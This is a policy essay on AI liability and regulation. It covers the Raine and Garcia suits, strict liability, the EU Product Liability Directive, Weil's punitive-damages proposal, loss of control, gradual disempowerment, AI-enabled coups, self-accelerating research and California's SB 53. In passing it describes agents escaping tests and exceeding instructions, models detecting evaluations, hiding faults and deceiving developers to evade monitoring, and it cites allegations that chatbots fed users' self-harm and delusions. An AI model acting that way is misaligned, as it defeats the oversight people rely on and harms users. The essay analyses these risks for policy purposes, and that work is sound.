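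In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Matt and Maria Raine sued over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, in 2025. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports their claim that ChatGPT validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts". OpenAI denies responsibility and attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" and "unintended use" of the product. OpenAI is using intended use as a defence, whereas in medicine it determines what a maker has to test. Intended use limits a maker's responsibility less in product law, which generally holds makers responsible for misuse they could have foreseen.

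A California court has grouped *Raine* with 11 other cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces the request to group them, which describes the first eight cases. Four of those eight accuse OpenAI of breaking California's law against encouraging suicide. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, violating a safety statute can itself establish negligence.

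Grouping the cases before one judge doesn't decide any of them. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (May 2026) listed several unsettled questions, starting with whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI maintains, a "software based service". OpenAI has made a similar argument in Florida, where families are suing over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In November it asked the federal court there to dismiss their amended claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

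### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Courts apply strict liability to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. The editorial in DT Next compares this to keeping a tiger, where the owner is responsible for a bite even if he trained and guarded the animal well.

The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. Judges consider whether the activity carries a high risk of harm, whether any harm is likely to be great, and whether the risk would remain even with reasonable care. They also consider whether the activity is uncommon, whether it is inappropriate for its location, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community. They weigh the factors together, so an activity doesn't have to meet all six.

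A chatbot is a poor candidate because hundreds of millions of people use one. The hospital's agent is not much better, since booking scans is ordinary work and checking its logins would remove much of the risk. The strongest candidate is a laboratory's test of a model's hacking abilities, which few organisations carry out and which can hurt strangers. A lawyer writing on Mondaq argues that the 2026 incidents satisfy all six factors. The third, that reasonable care cannot remove the risk, is doubtful. If better isolation would have kept a model inside its test, reasonable care was enough, and the developer's failure was ordinary negligence. The lawyer replies that agents also exceeded their instructions in British government tests where internet access was deliberate.

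US lawmakers applied strict liability to early aircraft, and many states returned to ordinary negligence once flying became common. Liability for AI could follow the same course. John McGinnis, a law professor quoted by JURIST, opposes strict liability for AI because he argues that courts can't know enough to weigh AI's full effects and may discourage systems that do far more good than harm. His objection is stronger for a medical chatbot, which may help many people who never appear in court, than for a hacking test that escapes containment. Strict liability would also spare victims of an escaped test from having to prove what a careful laboratory would have done.

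### Europe's answer

American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product, but the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts it as one however a company supplies it, including as a cloud service. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers, while free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault.

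A court deciding whether a product is defective will consider its cybersecurity, the effect of updates and its ability to keep learning after sale. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that compensation now covers medically recognised psychological harm, which matters for chatbots, and the loss of personal data.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a case against a company that holds most of the evidence. Courts can order the company to disclose it. According to Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive*, if the company refuses, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court presumes a defect unless the company proves otherwise. If a manufacturer's own software update caused the defect, the manufacturer generally can't escape liability by arguing that the defect arose later.

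The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which was also the deadline for member states to pass it into national law. A model released earlier stays under the 1985 directive unless its developer substantially modifies it. Developers replace their models so often that this exception should shrink quickly. National delays may matter more, because a directive normally takes effect between private parties only through national law, so victims in late countries may have to wait to use the new rules. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that only Hungary had passed its law by June 2026. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, although its government said it would meet the deadline.

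Under the new rules, an injured patient could sue the maker of the scheduling agent, but the hospital couldn't, because only natural persons can claim. Manufacturers keep a defence for defects that no one could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may limit it in some cases. A developer might use this defence if its model had detected the safety tests and behaved well in them.

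The EU once planned a separate law on liability for AI. Micallef Grimaud (2026) says in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* that the European Commission withdrew the proposal in late 2025, leaving fault-based claims to national law.

### Proof, and victims who are not customers

Even under a favourable rule on defects, the victim must still prove that the product caused the harm. This is hard in suicide cases because suicide usually has several causes. Sewell's therapist, who didn't know about Character.AI, blamed social media. An AI agent's actions are easier to trace if someone keeps good logs, and a column in SC Media proposes that AI systems keep tamper-evident records of what they did and on whose instructions.

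Logs would not be enough for the hospital's patients to prove that a delay caused their injuries. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients with a certain cancer die if they are scanned on time, and 40 die if the scan is late. The delay causes ten of the 40 deaths, or a quarter. A US plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, so all 40 families could lose. Some states make an exception in medical malpractice cases and allow compensation for a lost chance of survival.

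Product liability can protect people who never bought, used or relied on the product, contrary to what the article on Mondaq says. In *Garcia*, the judge noted that Florida had long ago extended strict product liability to foreseeable bystanders. She also cited a Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver sued over the company's allegedly distracting app.

Some lawsuits against OpenAI test whether it is liable when ChatGPT's users hurt other people. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two suits over a man who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. One suit is for his estate and the other for hers, and a federal judge has refused to treat them as the same case. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), a woman says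 that OpenAI's automated system closed her stalker's account and an employee reopened it the next day. If she can prove this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

Product liability has a more serious gap for models that nobody has sold. If an agent escapes from an internal test and hacks a company, product liability may not apply because the agent had not reached the market. The company would then have to rely on negligence or the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities. US courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, the kind many hacking victims suffer.

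### When a company can't pay for the harm

Liability deters harm because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. This deterrent weakens when the damages could exceed the company's assets. Suppose an AI developer's conduct has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $1 billion, so society would gain if the developer spent anything up to that amount to remove the risk. But if the developer has only $50 billion in assets, it can't lose more than that. Its expected liability is a thousandth of that, or $50 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more on prevention.

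Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it is worse with smaller developers. A company with $1 billion in assets would have an expected liability of $1 million for the same risk. The calculation also assumes that courts would still function after the catastrophe.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024) that courts should award punitive damages in near misses, where an AI system does limited harm in a way that shows it could easily have done far more. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would drop that requirement and base the award on the size of the risk the developer took. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance.

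In the example, punitive damages have to make up the missing $950 million of expected liability. If the same conduct has a 10% chance of leading to a near miss that a victim notices and successfully sues over, the award should be $950 million divided by 0.1, or $9.5 billion. The developer could pay that, though it would be badly hurt. If the chance is only 1%, the award rises to $95 billion, which is more than the developer has. The proposal can make up the full $950 million only if the chance of a successful near-miss case is at least 1.9%.

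The award also depends on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can estimate with confidence. If that chance is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the right award falls from $9.5 billion to $950 million. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by more than a factor of ten, and each side would bring its own experts.

US constitutional law is a more immediate obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If a near miss caused $10 million in damage, a ratio of nine to one would allow $90 million, less than a hundredth of the award Weil's approach requires. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. State legislatures could remove the malice requirement, but they can't override these limits.

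Compulsory insurance avoids the constitutional problem. Suppose the developer had to buy $200 billion of cover on top of its own assets. A fair premium for this risk would be $200 million, which would raise the developer's expected cost from $50 million to $250 million, still only a quarter of the expected loss. Insurers can also demand precautions, as cyber insurers did when they made extra login checks a condition of cover. However, insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, and no such records exist for an AI catastrophe. AI law might follow the example of nuclear power. Since 1957, US law has required reactor operators to carry insurance, but it also caps their total liability.

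Weil's proposal would improve incentives to prevent dangers that come with repeated, visible warnings, such as agents that break into other companies' systems. It would do little about a model that behaved well until it could cause a catastrophe, because there would be no near miss to sue over.

### What lawsuits did to other industries

Smokers began suing tobacco companies in the 1950s and won almost nothing for four decades, partly because the companies disputed causation and blamed smokers for their own choices. The industry changed much more after states sued in the 1990s to recover the cost of treating smokers. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop advertising on billboards. The state suits against OpenAI resemble the states' tobacco suits, and a state that sues over misleading claims doesn't have to prove what caused any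 one person's death.

Car makers lost an important defence in 1916, when New York's highest court let an injured driver sue Buick even though he had bought the car from a dealer. In 1968 a federal appeals court held that manufacturers had to take reasonable care to protect people in a crash, because crashes are foreseeable. Congress had already authorised federal safety standards in 1966, so it's hard to separate the effects of lawsuits and regulation.

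Social media is the closest precedent for chatbots. Thousands of cases over harm to young people go back to 2021, but jury selection for the first trial in the main California proceeding began only in January 2026, according to *Social Media Giants on Trial in California as Courts Revisit Tech Immunity* (Batt, 2026). Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA* reports that lawyers were still arguing in August about whether to combine the second and third trials. An editorial in DT Next says that Meta has since agreed to pay states billions of dollars and begin changing its policies towards children.

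In all three industries, many people suffered similar injuries over many years, which gave lawyers time to gather evidence and companies time to change. Chatbot injuries may follow the same pattern. But five years passed between the first social media cases and the first trial in California, and a frontier developer replaces its best model several times in that time.

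## The case that the most serious concerns are left out

The tobacco industry changed only after decades of similar injuries, and people in the other existing fields also learn mostly from failure. Security teams patch flaws that someone has found, air accident investigators study wreckage, and drug regulators count side effects. They can do this because people survive most failures, similar failures recur until someone acts, and it is clear what the product should have done.

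Critics of full reduction argue that the AI failure they fear most could be the first of its kind, with no earlier records to learn from. It could also be irreversible, so any lesson would come too late to use. And the AI system could resist correction, for example by hiding a fault from engineers, which a leaking pump can't do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the point about irreversibility in "Existential Risks" (2002), arguing that humanity can't use trial and error against a disaster that would wipe it out or permanently ruin its prospects.

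### Release now or wait

Suppose a new model is worth 100 units to society if it is safe. Studying it for a year would reduce that benefit to 90 but would reveal whether it is safe. Let *p* be the chance that the model is unsafe and *D* the damage it would then do. Immediate release has an expected value of 100(1 − *p*) − *Dp*, and waiting has an expected value of 90(1 − *p*), so waiting is better when *p* is greater than 10/(10 + *D*).

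If the developer can withdraw an unsafe model after 50 units of damage, the threshold is about 17%. Below that, it makes sense to release the model and learn from what goes wrong, as software companies do. If nobody can withdraw it and the damage reaches 1,000 units, the threshold falls to about 1%. Economists have used similar reasoning since at least 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied it to decisions about developing wilderness.

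The calculation depends on two disputed assumptions. The first is that *p* can be estimated reliably, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny for an AI catastrophe. The second is that the year of study will reveal whether the model is safe, which test awareness may prevent. If the study reveals nothing, waiting only loses 10 units, and the real choice is whether to release the model at all.

Defenders of existing fields can reply that engineers already plan for disasters that have not happened. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Its analysts worked out which combinations of broken parts and human mistakes could melt the core, then combined the rates of those failures and mistakes. Nobody has a comparable list of parts and failure rates for a frontier model.

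The method also works best when failures are independent. If three safeguards each fail independently once in 100 attempts, all three fail together once in a million. Engineers know about common causes of failure, such as a flood that disables every backup generator. But a capable system looking for a way past the safeguards would deliberately search for an attempt on which all three fail, so the true chance could be far higher than one in a million.

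Narayanan and Kapoor would call such a system speculative, and much of their confidence comes from the history of earlier technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that although many past predictions of sudden change were wrong, a future one could still be right. Taken to its limit, their reasoning from history would mean that no change could ever be greater than those before it. The objection is sound, but it shows only that an unprecedented failure is possible. If that possibility is more than negligible, it is enough to defeat full reduction, though it doesn't determine how much a government should spend on prevention.

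### What a definition based on engineering excludes

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against fully reducing AI safety to a branch of safety engineering, and their argument doesn't rely on catastrophe. They want a definition of AI safety that explains why its research belongs together and that helps to reduce harm. They argue that defining it as a branch of safety engineering does neither.

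Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the comparison with engineering has to mean more than a shared interest in preventing harm. AI safety must also use engineers' methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are. Their examples of central research that doesn't use these methods include theoretical work on whether intelligent systems would tend to seek power, philosophical work on alignment, and proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them. If funders and governments listened only to engineers, they would neglect this work however much harm it could prevent.

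Harding and Kirk-Giannini go too far when they also say that harms from autonomous agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering. Leveson's method could have revealed the missing alert at the hospital without any theory of why the agent misbehaved. But her method depends on people being able to decide what counts as a loss. It can't be used to settle whether a hospital should value speed over fairness, or whether an AI system's own interests should count.

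Harding and Kirk-Giannini also reject limiting AI safety to future catastrophes. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it was trained on, so separating the two hides a common cause. They consider some catastrophic risks, such as the permanent loss of democratic control, to be larger versions of harms that researchers already study. They worry that companies could talk about distant disasters while resisting rules on present harms. Anyone who thinks catastrophic risks deserve priority therefore has to defend that view on its merits, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect the defence would fail.

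Their argument concerns how to organise research. A research field can work with a broad definition, but a statute has to specify what officials may and may not do, so lawmakers have a better reason than researchers to divide harms among existing agencies. If they do, some concerns may not be assigned to any agency, and the table lists five candidates.

| Concern | Nearest existing term | What is lost |
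|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss of control | Containment, in arms control and biosafety | The system may plan its own escape and resist recapture |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Job losses, in labour and social policy | People can keep their incomes and still lose their say |
| Power concentrated in whoever commands AI | Monopoly, in antitrust; abuse of office, in constitutional law | AI can replace the people who might refuse an order |
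| AI research that speeds itself up | Arms race, in arms control | The danger lies in the rate of progress as well as in any one system |
| Possible moral status of AI systems | Cruelty, in animal welfare law | Behaviour is poor evidence of feeling, and one model can run as many copies |

### Permanent loss of control

Arms control already deals with technology that could destroy a civilisation. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let inspectors visit bases to check. Such treaties assume that a government commands each weapon and that other governments can deter that government. An AI system outside anyone's control would have no government to sign a treaty or fear retaliation.

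Biosafety is closer in one respect, because a released organism can spread too far to be recalled. Australian officials introduced cane toads in 1935 to control beetles, and nobody has managed to remove them since. The comparison conveys irreversibility well, but the people most worried about AI also expect a capable system to work out how its developers plan to contain it, which toads can't do.

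The best reply is that this is speculative, partly because people will have AI tools of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI is more intelligent than people who can use it as a tool. *AI is Not Normal Technology* answers with the example of chess. For years after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov argued that a person and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone, but by around 2013 the person had stopped adding anything. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess and attribute it to the computer's speed. They expect people to do better in fields where it isn't possible to predict much more than experts already do.

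Chess is an imperfect comparison for either side. An overseer only has to stop an AI system when it does something dangerous, not improve its moves, and even a weak player can unplug a chess computer. The difficulty is knowing when. A weak player often can't tell a brilliant sacrifice from a blunder, and an overseer may have the same trouble with an agent that understands the work better than she does.

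### Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose control without any AI system breaking a rule. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need taxpayers to fund them, and officials and soldiers to carry out their orders.

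Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions would lose this reason to look after people if AI replaced them in most of these roles. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a company that insisted on close human supervision could lose business to one that didn't, and governments would feel similar pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that rely on oil revenue, which can be less attentive to their citizens.

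This could happen on a small scale at the hospital. Suppose its managers fix the password problem and let the agent book scans, then plan staff rotas, and eventually choose which services to fund. At each stage the agent does what the managers ask and the results improve. Ten years later, nobody on the staff understands the decisions well enough to challenge them. A security team would find no breach, a medical regulator would find no faulty device, and a lawyer would find no injured patient.

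One reply is that older policy fields cover gradual loss of control, though not software security, healthcare or consumer protection. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) suggests that much of the work of handling this risk would happen downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's economic needs. Labour and social policy have tools for that, such as taxing the profits from AI and paying everyone an income.

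Kulveit and colleagues answer that such payments would shift the problem onto the state. Citizens would depend on the government for income, but the government would no longer need their work or taxes. They also describe a milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", in which people stay wealthy but make fewer and fewer decisions. Ordinary growth and income statistics would not reveal this, so they propose measuring AI's share of the economy separately and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They call the eventual loss of influence "effectively irreversible", because people would need the influence they had lost to win it back.

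The scenario is also speculative. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while companies still needed most of their workers, those workers would keep their bargaining power. The comparison with oil states is inconclusive too, since Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. Its democratic institutions were already strong, which suggests that governments should establish protections for citizens while they still depend on those citizens.

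### Power in the hands of a few

Solving alignment could make another danger worse, because a system that reliably obeys its owner gives that owner more power. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, Amodei treats AI seizing power and autocratic states using AI for repression as different ways AI could lead to disaster.

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. The coup attempt by Soviet hardliners in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated police and armies would weaken this check, because a government would no longer have to fear losing its forces' loyalty. "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group might get such power, for example by having exclusive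 access to the most capable systems or by secretly training widely used systems to be loyal to it.

Antitrust law exists to limit private power, but it mostly deals with power in markets, such as a company's ability to raise prices, reduce quality or keep out competitors. An antitrust agency might see nothing wrong with a developer that has a modest market share and keeps its best model for its own use.

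Constitutional law comes closer because it divides power among institutions. But the US Constitution mainly restrains governments, not companies. It also relies on officials to obey the courts, which have no forces of their own. If one person commanded the AI systems that carry out the law, a court's ruling would take effect only if that person chose to follow it.

The best reply to the concern is that constitutional law can be extended. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Amodei supports "civil liberties-focused legislation" against abuses of AI in democracies, and great caution about autonomous weapons and surveillance. Legislators could require a human officer to approve arrests and the use of force, and require government AI systems to refuse clearly illegal orders, as soldiers must. Judges already understand the concepts in these rules, so the wording translates well. Enforcing the rules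 would be harder, because an inspector would have to find a hidden loyalty in a model that may detect that it is being inspected.

The vocabulary of AI safety also leaves out some concerns. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define the field as preventing harm, and they say that questions about power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into that language. For example, a benevolent person who controlled everyone's AI systems might harm nobody and still have no right to that control.

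### AI research that speeds itself up

AI companies increasingly use their own models to build the next ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that this practice had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and he called on developers to improve their models more slowly. He was also responding to the July breach of Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

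Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from such weak models. He argues that researchers could now use an extra year or two to greatly reduce the risk. He wants outside evaluators to work inside each company, companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments to coordinate internationally.

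The evidence that AI is accelerating its own development comes largely from the companies building it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that a typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier. That is a large change in how the engineers work, but it doesn't show that progress sped up by the same amount.

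Regulators usually ask whether a particular product is safe enough. A model could pass that test and still shorten the time available to examine its successor. Suppose a developer takes six months to build a model, and each new model reduces the time needed for the next by a third. The second model takes 4 months, the third takes about 2.7 months, and the total stays under 18 months however many models the developer builds. Real projects would reach other limits first, such as the supply of chips and the time that experiments take, but the intervals could become too short for people to examine each model well before those limits applied.

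Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a legal speed limit. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a developer would have to wait about 60 to 90 days after a large gain in capability before using the new model to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend the wait. Amodei compares this to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026).

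With a 90-day wait, at most about four generations of models a year could each help build the next. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would allow about 26 and so barely slow a fast cycle. Developers could also keep working with their older models during the wait. Amodei presents the trial as a first step, and Anthropic has separately delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

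Arms control is the nearest precedent because it restrains rivals that don't trust one another. But inspectors can count missiles much more easily than they can measure the speed of research. This is partly why Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies, and he cites bank supervision as a precedent.

Antitrust law can treat a proposed safety measure as a harm to consumers. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint slowdown could count as competitors agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation, which the Sherman Act may forbid. Paying subscribers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on this basis. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the subscribers say that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, though they don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

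Several antitrust experts reply that existing law leaves AI companies enough room to collaborate on safety. David Lawrence, a former Justice Department official, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe promote competition, as Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the department's antitrust division, says that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which quotes Kanter, notes that the government's 2014 policy on sharing information about cyberattacks doesn't necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate their pace of development or release dates.

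A waiting period set by law would avoid most of this problem. US antitrust law already has one, which generally requires companies planning a large merger to notify the government and wait 30 days. The legal wording exists, but no agency has the power to apply it to AI research.

The more serious objection is that policymakers can't act yet. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that President Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and that China Daily has criticised a global safety framework that excludes China. Others think the plan proposed by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI. Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and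 undesirable.

Scientists have slowed their own research before. In 1974, leading molecular biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Most of those experiments resumed after scientists agreed on safety rules the next year at a conference at Asilomar in California. But these biologists were a small community, and few of them had products to sell. AI companies compete for customers and investors, so each has a reason to want its rivals to slow down first. Andrew Ferguson, the current FTC chairman, suspects a similar commercial motive. He told an audience that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect established companies from competition.

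### The possible interests of AI systems

Software security, medicine and product law all treat an AI system as a thing that its owner may copy, alter or delete. That would be a mistake if some systems had moral status, meaning that their interests mattered for their own sake. In "Taking AI Welfare Seriously" (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that conscious or strongly agentic AI systems are a realistic possibility in the near future. They didn't claim that any existing system was conscious, but they urged companies to start assessing their models.

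Animal welfare law offers some guidance because it protects creatures that can't describe what they feel. In 2022, Britain formally recognised octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient after a review led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch. The reviewers looked for signs such as an animal tending its wounds or accepting some pain in return for a reward.

These signs are much less reliable in a language model. It is trained on human writing, which is full of descriptions of pain, so it can produce convincing signs of distress whether or not it feels anything. Birch calls this the gaming problem. Another difficulty is that animal welfare law protects individual animals, while thousands of copies of one model may run at once, and nobody knows whether they would count as one individual or many.

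Consumer protection can make it harder to find out whether AI models have feelings. The judge in *Garcia* let a deception claim proceed over chatbots that allegedly insisted they were real people. A regulator could similarly stop companies from selling chatbots that claim to have feelings, which would protect users from manipulation. But if developers trained every model to deny having feelings, researchers could not use those denials as evidence.

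The best reply is that governments can't act on moral status while researchers have no accepted test for it. This is a good reason not to give AI systems legal rights now, but a weaker objection to precautions with few drawbacks. In 2025, Anthropic let some of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, which doesn't affect most users. A ban on shutting down or retraining models would have far greater drawbacks, because developers would lose their main ways of correcting systems that may have no interests.

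## The middle position: AI-specific laws built from existing tools

Loss of control over an AI system doesn't fit naturally into any existing policy field, but governments can use some existing tools to deal with it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that name hazards from AI safety and impose familiar duties to address them. The largest developers must publish safety plans, report serious incidents and describe the risks of their new models. Illinois will also require them to hire an auditor every year.

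Supporters of AI-specific laws borrow remedies from existing law but keep some of the vocabulary of AI safety. An emergency services office can handle an incident report without a theory of misalignment, but developers have to know which events to report. A law about data breaches or faulty products doesn't require them to report a model that deceives its own engineers.

### Developers, models or uses

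Lawmakers writing a frontier AI law first have to decide whether to regulate models with certain properties, particular uses of AI, or the companies that build the most capable systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating the companies. Dean Ball is a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

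Laws that regulate models usually apply above a certain amount of training compute, the number of calculations used to train the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider training compute a poor guide to danger. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it has more time to work on a question, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly took fewer calculations than the usual threshold of 10²⁶.

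Training compute is also hard to count. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to include failed training runs, or the compute another model used to generate training data. If states decided differently, a model could be covered in one state but not in another. A law could instead apply to models that show dangerous behaviour, but developers would then have a reason not to look for it.

Regulating how AI is used has different problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required businesses to write impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. They argue that the bill defined a decision so broadly that a company might need an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad. Another problem is that the people who use a model can't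 do much about a tendency it acquired in training.

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate the company that develops the AI, as US law often does with banks and insurers. Drug law can concentrate on the product because a maker's later actions rarely make a drug that has left the factory more dangerous. By contrast, regulators supervise banks because a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. AI developers resemble banks because they keep changing their models and use some of them to build or monitor others. Some dangers also don't come from a model's properties, such as a spy stealing a valuable algorithm or an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems.

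The paper's sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous year or plans to spend that much this year. A company might try to escape the rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but bank regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous capabilities could spread to developers below the threshold. If that happened, they would want heavy investment in making infrastructure more resilient (also Narayanan and Kapoor's main remedy), and they admit that they have no very good answer for the remaining risks.

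The comparison with banks is persuasive about whom to regulate but less useful for deciding what to require. Bank supervisors can check whether a bank holds enough capital to absorb its losses, but there is no equivalent measure for AI developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe options ranging from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face, but they don't take a position on how strict the rules should be.

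### What SB 53 covers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first state law specifically about frontier AI safety, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It combines two of the approaches that Ball and Ramakrishnan compare. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of the heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

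Revenue is easy to verify, but a revenue threshold can exclude a well-funded company with nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that raised $1 billion in 2024, said it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligent system. A company like that could spend heavily on frontier research for years without becoming a large frontier developer under SB 53. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would be more likely to cover it.

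The law's main concept is "catastrophic risk". In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
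- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The item about crimes draws on criminal law but doesn't require anyone to show that a machine can commit murder. A court would still have to decide how to treat intent, which often separates murder from an accident. The item about evading control comes from AI safety and has no real precedent in other law.

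This definition covers only one of the five concerns in the previous section that don't clearly fit an existing policy area, permanent loss of control. It leaves out gradual loss of human influence, which doesn't happen in a single incident. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not cover an administration that used AI to concentrate power by legal means.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Three kinds of incident require actual harm: harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or bodily injury.

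The remaining kind is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Nobody has to be hurt, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Existing law punishes companies that deceive regulators or customers, as Volkswagen did, but its drafters had no reason to address products that deceive their makers. The weakness is that a developer can report only the deception it detects.

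SB 53 does not define loss of control. If a delayed scan injured a patient, the hospital's managers might say that they had lost control of their agent, while the developer might reply that the managers could have switched it off at any time. The law requires only developers to report, and the developer might never hear about the case. But members of the public can also submit reports, so the hospital could still report it.

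### What SB 53 borrows

Most of the duties in SB 53 have precedents. Large developers have to publish a "frontier AI framework", a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. US chemical plants that hold large amounts of dangerous substances have had to write risk management plans since the 1990s. SB 53 also requires developers to report safety incidents. Incident reporting is routine in aviation, and in 2002 California became the first state to make companies notify people whose personal data had been stolen.

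The whistleblower rules in SB 53 resemble those in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting fraud at Enron. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. The developer must send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who raised the concern.

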